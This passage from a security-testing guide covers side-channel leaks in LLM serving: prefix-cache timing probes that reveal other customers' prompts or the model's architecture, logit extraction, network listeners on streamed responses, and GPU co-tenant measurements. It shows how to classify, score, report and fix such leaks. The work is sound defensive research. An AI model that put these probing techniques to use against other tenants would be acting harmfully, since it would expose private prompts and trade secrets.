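A hypothetical mid-sized provider has 40 business customers. It rents a whole machine with eight H100 GPUs and uses it to run an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Every request begins with the same 2,000-token system prompt, which contains no customer data, followed by about 500 private tokens. By the earlier prefill estimate, the system prompt takes 88 milliseconds to compute and the private part takes 22. If generating the answer takes another 100 milliseconds of GPU time per request, averaged over the batch, then a request needs 122 milliseconds with full sharing.

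The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate salt. If customers send requests so rarely that their copy of the system prompt has always expired, every request takes the extra 88 milliseconds. The capacity ratio is then 1 + 88/122, or 1.72, so the provider loses 42 percent of its capacity. If the copy has expired for only one request in ten, the loss is about 7 percent. Keeping 40 copies takes about 26 gigabytes for a model built like Llama 3 70B, which fits easily beside 140 gigabytes of weights in 640 gigabytes of GPU memory.

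A provider with busy customers should therefore use the salts and accept the small loss. One with many occasional customers has good reason to modify its engine so that the salt starts after the system prompt. Mirage or SafeKV would add little, since the customers' requests share hardly any text beyond that prompt. If people within one customer's company shouldn't see each other's work, the provider can use a salt for each user, which strengthens the case for sharing the system prompt.

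The provider should also stream its answers in equal-sized messages at a steady rate, particularly if customers ask about health or legal matters. The provider has no co-tenants and the model's weights are public, so it needs confidential computing only if its customers want protection from the staff of the company that owns the machine.

Repeating the two-account audit will show whether the salts work. With one salt per customer, a second customer's request should no longer get a cache hit on text that only the first customer has sent. If the salt starts after the system prompt, requests should still hit the cached system prompt, but not the private text that follows it.

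## Classifying and reporting a finding

A tester who finds a leak has to file it under a category, and the category can determine which team gets the ticket. If the tester files a leaking prompt cache under Unbounded Consumption, the ticket will probably go to the team that sets rate limits. That team may lower a quota and close the ticket, even though the law firm's competitor needs only one request to exploit the leak.

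### OWASP's wording in 2025

In LLM10:2025, OWASP describes attackers who exploit input filtering to extract weights and architectural information, but the filters that Debenedetti's team studied didn't leak weights.

OWASP's example scenario describes a different mechanism. The attacker "bypasses input filtering techniques and preambles" and transfers model information to a machine they control. The filter is only an obstacle, and the information apparently leaves over an ordinary connection. OWASP also recommends restricting the model's access to networks, internal services and APIs as a defence against side channels. That could stop a hijacked model from sending out files, but it wouldn't change how long an answer takes. A model can't recite its own weights, so it would need a tool that can read the weight files, and the fault would then lie in the file permissions.

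Only one of the entry's ten references is mainly about learning a secret through a side channel. In *I Know What You See* (2018), Wei, Luo and colleagues measured the power draw of a reconfigurable chip while it ran a small image classifier. They reconstructed the input image without knowing the network's detailed parameters, and recognition accuracy on handwritten digits reached 89 percent. The attack recovers a user's input rather than the model's weights or architecture.

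Several other references concern models stolen or copied by other means. Carlini's team used token scores, Alpaca's developers trained one model on another's answers, and *Runaway LLaMA* is about leaked weight files. Side channels can expose weights, as Batina's team showed with a probe beside a microcontroller, but that attack did not involve input filters.

LLM02:2025, Sensitive Information Disclosure, plausibly covers the same leaks. OWASP lists confidential business data and the training methods and source code of closed models as sensitive, and warns that applications can expose proprietary algorithms. The weights and architecture of a closed model fit that description well. The channel fits less well, because OWASP describes applications exposing data "through their output", and a response time isn't output in the usual sense.

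Read literally, neither entry exactly describes a case where one customer discovers another's prompt by timing the cache. LLM10:2025 covers side channels but mentions only leaks of weights and architecture, while LLM02:2025 covers customers' data but mentions only leaks through output.

OWASP's references show that information disclosure and unbounded consumption overlap. Both entries cite Proof Pudding, an attack on Proofpoint's email filter in which researchers collected the scores that the filter wrote into message headers and used them to train a copy of the classifier. The attack fits both categories because the headers disclosed the scores and the researchers needed many of them.

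### The edition of August 2026

In the edition OWASP published in August 2026, Unbounded Consumption is LLM06 and Sensitive Information Disclosure is still LLM02. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security-testing company Citadelo. The description of its contents below relies on press and vendor accounts, so a tester who cites the new edition should take the exact wording from the document.

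The accounts agree that Unbounded Consumption now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends very little to make the provider spend a lot. Another vendor's article, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), recommends defences including token-aware cost controls, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. Counting requests isn't enough, because one request to a reasoning model can cost far more than another.

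Side channels fit this version of the category less well. A cache probe uses about as much compute as any other request, and a successful one uses less because the server skips part of the prefill. Listening on the network uses none of the provider's compute.

Some accounts of the disclosure category include timing leaks. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a training company, lists observable timing and token-length patterns as channels of LLM02:2026. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* also puts side-channel timing there, though its table numbers several other categories differently from the rest of the coverage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the category now covers exposure through any "unauthorized channel", which would remove the difficulty with the word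 "output". Citadelo says that severity depends on what a recipient can learn, not on whether the disclosed text reads like ordinary language. By that test, a cache hit can count as a disclosure even though it returns none of the victim's text.

Two other categories can apply. HackerDNA places semantic caches under LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and describes how result counts, scores and timing can reveal other tenants' documents. If a cache attack recovers a system prompt, LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure, also applies. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover system prompts, so severity depends mostly on what the operator put in the prompt.

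None of these accounts establishes which category now covers side channels that expose weights and architecture. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Unbounded Consumption still includes the theft of intellectual property through model cloning. That suggests OWASP hasn't moved every kind of model theft to the disclosure category, but cloning a model from its answers doesn't require a side channel. SC Media, in an article it produced with OWASP, says the guidance emphasizes that risks increasingly overlap, but the article doesn't discuss whether these two categories do.

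A report should give the edition as well as the number, because the same number can refer to different risks. "LLM10" means Unbounded Consumption in the 2025 list and Improper Output Handling in the 2026 one. "LLM06" has also changed, and used to mean Excessive Agency.

### Consumption, disclosure or both

The case for classifying a finding as Unbounded Consumption is strongest when an attacker copies a model by training another on its answers. The provider meant to sell each answer, and none is confidential by itself, so the harm comes from the quantity and the obvious fix is to limit it. The same controls help against floods of requests, which gives one team a reason to handle both. OWASP made this argument in 2025, writing that denial of service, financial attacks and model cloning depend on "a common class of security vulnerability".

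This argument applies to some side-channel attacks, because they also need many measurements. But a report that files a network listener or a single cache probe under unbounded consumption directs readers to a control that can't stop either attack.

Classifying a finding by what leaked keeps its category the same when attacks improve. A successor to PromptPeek, for example, needs far fewer requests per token, so a quota low enough to stop the first attack may be too high to stop the second, but both attacks harm the same people. However, an engineer can learn little about the fix from the label "disclosure", which covers everything from a timing difference to a chatbot that repeats its training data.

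Recording both categories keeps all the information, and OWASP's use of Proof Pudding is a precedent. But the company can then count one fault twice in its statistics, and two teams may each assume the other is fixing it. Recording one category as primary and the other as a cross-reference avoids most of these problems.

### How other frameworks divide the matter

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware flaws maintained by the research organization MITRE, classifies flaws by what is wrong with the product. CWE-208, Observable Timing Discrepancy, applies when two operations take different times and an observer can learn something security-relevant from the difference. It descends from CWE-200, which covers the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorized actor. CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption, is on a different branch and applies when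 a product doesn't properly control the use of a limited resource. A server can have both flaws, and a report can cite both. Adding a quota may address CWE-400, but CWE-208 still applies if the cache's timing difference remains.

MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that sorts techniques by the attacker's immediate goal. It lists model extraction through an inference API under Exfiltration, and denial of service and Cost Harvesting (running up the victim's bill) under Impact.

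*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the property they violate. It treats model extraction as a privacy attack and mentions side channels in that context, citing work by Batina's team on electromagnetic side channels. It treats attacks that increase energy use or response time as attacks on availability.

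ATLAS and NIST both separate stealing a model from exhausting a service, and CWE separates the flaws behind them. Unlike them, OWASP's 2025 list groups the two together. This grouping isn't necessarily wrong for developers deciding which controls to build, but it's a poor guide to the harm.

Invicti reports that a single appendix in the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE. The nine include two NIST documents, but not NIST AI 100-2. The appendix maps whole categories, so a tester still has to choose the CWE entry that fits the fault. LeftoverLocals, for example, is a case of uncleared memory (CWE-226), not a timing flaw.

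### The vLLM advisory as a model

In May 2025, vLLM's maintainers published a security advisory, CVE-2025-46570, on timing leaks from the engine's prefix cache. They judged the timing difference large enough to exploit and classified the weakness as CWE-208. NVIDIA also describes the effect of shared prefix caching as "timing-based information disclosure".

The maintainers rated the severity at 2.6 out of 10, which counts as low, using version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rating combines these judgements:

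- The attacker works over the network and needs an ordinary account.
- The attack is complex, because it depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control.
- Another user has to do something first. In this case, the victim has to send a prompt.
- The attacker learns a little confidential information and can't change data or interrupt the service.

For a flaw like this one, CVSS calculates the score as

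score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × K × P × U

and rounds it up to one decimal place. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The second term measures how easy the attack is. In the advisory, V is 0.85 for network access, K is 0.44 for high complexity, P is 0.62 for an ordinary account and U is 0.62 for the other user's action, so this term comes to 1.18. A low loss of confidentiality adds 1.41, for a total of 2.59.

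The formula gives confidentiality and availability equal weight. Merely moving a "low" from one to the other leaves the score at 2.6. The result changes when the tester asks what the leak actually does:

| Judgement about the same cache leak | Score |
|---|---|
| Low loss of confidentiality, as published | 2.6 |
| High loss of confidentiality, because the attacker can recover a whole sensitive prompt | 4.8 |
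| The same, at a company where confidentiality matters more than usual | 6.6 |
| Availability only, with no loss because the service keeps running | 0.0 |

The third row uses CVSS's optional adjustment for a particular environment. The last row shows the danger of treating a leak as a resource problem, since someone who considers only availability can correctly conclude that there was no impact. By comparison, a flood that any customer can easily send and that takes the service down scores 6.5.

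The published rating is reasonable for a general advisory, because most deployments reveal little to an attacker. A law firm or a clinic should judge the severity for itself. If a tester can only confirm that someone sent a known text, "low" is often right, although confirming a planned merger could do serious damage. Recovering whole medical forms would justify "high".

The advisory lists version 0.9.0 as fixed, but that version only added an option to salt the cache. If an operator upgrades without setting salts, the leak remains, but a scanner that checks only version numbers will report it as fixed.

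### A rule for choosing the category

The following rule is a proposal and doesn't come from any of these frameworks. The tester names the secret, the observer and the channel, then asks whether a query limit alone would have prevented the leak, assuming ordinary customers could tolerate the limit and the provider could enforce it. If it would have, or if no secret leaked and the harm comes from the usage itself, the primary category is Unbounded Consumption. If the limit would not have prevented the leak, the primary category is Sensitive Information Disclosure.

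"Prevented" means that the secret expires or loses its value before the attacker can finish extracting it. A quota that only delays the leak of a lasting secret, such as a model's depth, hasn't prevented the leak.

The table uses the 2026 numbers, LLM06 for consumption and LLM02 for disclosure.

| Case | Secret | Observer | Channel | Would a query limit alone prevent it? | Primary category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
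| Cost-draining flood | None | API customer | None | No leak to prevent, but limits on use stop the harm | LLM06 |
| Logit extraction | Weights of the final layer | API customer | Token scores, an output channel | Only if the provider can recognize many accounts as one attacker | LLM06 if it can, otherwise LLM02 |
| Cache probe that reveals a prompt | Another customer's text | API customer | Time to first token, or a cached-token count | No, one request can be enough | LLM02 |
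| Cache probe that reveals architecture | Whether the model is decoder-only | API customer | Time to first token | No, several hundred requests are enough | LLM02 |
| Network listener | Topic or wording of a conversation | Anyone on the network path | Packet size and timing | No, the listener sends nothing during the conversation | LLM02 |
| GPU co-tenant | Architecture, or customers' activity | Program on the same hardware | Running times and counters | No, the measurements don't go through the API | LLM02 |

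Logit extraction is hard to classify because its feasibility depends on how many accounts an attacker can open. Under a daily quota, one account could need years to recover the model's final layer, longer than most models stay on sale, but a thousand accounts could finish in days. A company that sells only to verified businesses can reasonably classify the finding as unbounded consumption, but one that lets anyone open an account should classify it as information disclosure. In both cases, the report should cross-reference the other category. Restricting the token scores is a better fix than the quota.

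The classification also depends on which secret the tester names. Under a perfectly enforced limit of 10,000 requests a day, an attacker with one account could still have found the width of OpenAI's ada within 200 days, so the limit would only have delayed that smaller disclosure.

The same problem arises with the cache, where a quota stops someone who has to guess an account number but not someone who only wants to check one. When one fault exposes several secrets, the tester should classify it by the secret easiest to obtain. Otherwise the tester could report the hardest attack, conclude that a quota stops it, and leave the easy one open.

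When the attacker is a co-tenant, what leaked matters more than the category assigned to the finding. A leaked architecture does little harm if the model is open-weight. But *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes a co-tenant who recovers tokens through the processor's cache, and those tokens may belong to a customer.

The rule puts most side channels under LLM02, which contradicts OWASP's 2025 text on weights and architecture. If a client or an auditor still works from that edition, the report can cross-reference LLM10:2025 and explain in one sentence why a limit wouldn't be enough.

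### Who fixes the leak

Whoever controls the resource that leaks should own the fix. For a shared cache, that's the team that runs the serving engine, or the provider if the company buys access through an API. If a product sends all its users' requests under one key, the product team has to separate them. The gateway team can limit spending and requests.

Testers should report a leak through streamed answers to the team that formats and sends the messages, which may be at a content-delivery company whose network sits in front of the model server. Leaks between co-tenants go to the infrastructure team or the cloud host. If the fault is in an open-source engine, the tester should report it privately to the maintainers so they can prepare a fix before attackers read about it.

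### Who has to be told

Prompts often contain both personal data and trade secrets. Song and colleagues point out that system prompts and users' prompts can both have commercial value. A single cache leak can therefore create duties under privacy law and contracts.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. In the running example, the law firm would normally be the controller and the model service its processor. If the service learns of a personal data breach, it must tell the firm without undue delay. Under the regulation's original text, the firm then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to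 them is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version applies.

A successful test with invented prompts isn't a breach, because nobody's data reached the wrong person. It does show that a breach could have happened, so the operator has to look for evidence that someone used the leak. Its logs may not help much. Thousands of guesses at a form's contents would stand out, but a single probe with a copy of a contract looks like ordinary use, and a network listener leaves no trace in the server's logs. The operator should write down why it decided to notify or not to notify, including which uses of the leak its logs could not have recorded.

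Weights and architecture aren't normally personal data, so their loss mainly concerns the developer and its business partners. A company that serves someone else's closed model under licence may have to notify the developer and its own insurer. In the United States, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it's material. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their most capable models, including stolen weights. Learning from the cache that a model is decoder-only would hardly count as a material incident or a serious breach.

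Trade-secret law also gives a developer a reason to act on small leaks. In the United States and the EU, the law protects secrets only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. If a developer knows about a leak and leaves it open for a year, that could weaken its case against a rival who used the information.

### What evidence to keep

The evidence should let someone else repeat the test and check the conclusion. For a timing leak, it should include the raw times, the order of the trials, the threshold the tester chose in advance and the results of the controls. It should also include the dates, the model and engine versions, the cache settings and how the test accounts are related. For a negative result, the tester should add the smallest timing difference the test could have detected.

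The tester shouldn't collect more customer data than the finding requires. HackerDNA advises testers to stop at proof of impact and never keep or share real personal data they find. A cache audit that uses random letters avoids collecting customer data. If a test exposes a real customer's text, that is itself a disclosure, and the tester should tell the person responsible for privacy immediately.

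A hypothetical report on a shared cache could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Secret | Prompts of other customers, tested with random letters |
| Observer | Any customer with an ordinary account |
| Channel | Time to first token |
| Accounts | Two separate organizations |
| Result | Hits were faster in two runs of 250 hit and 250 miss trials, with p below 0.001 in each. The difference disappeared when the prober changed the first letter |
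| Effect of a query limit | Doesn't prevent the leak, because one request can reveal a known long document |
| Category | LLM02:2026, CWE-208 |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score of 2.6 for confirming a known text, 4.8 if an attacker can recover whole prompts |
| Owner | Serving-engine team |
| Fix | A separate salt for each customer |
| Retest | Same audit between the two organizations, on the updated server |

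The status of a fix also needs careful wording. McDonald and Bar Or's *Whisper Leak* (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*) tested random padding, token batching and packet injection as defenses against a network listener. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. A ticket for such a leak should therefore give the listener's detection and false-alarm rates before and after the change, and name the person who accepted the remaining risk.
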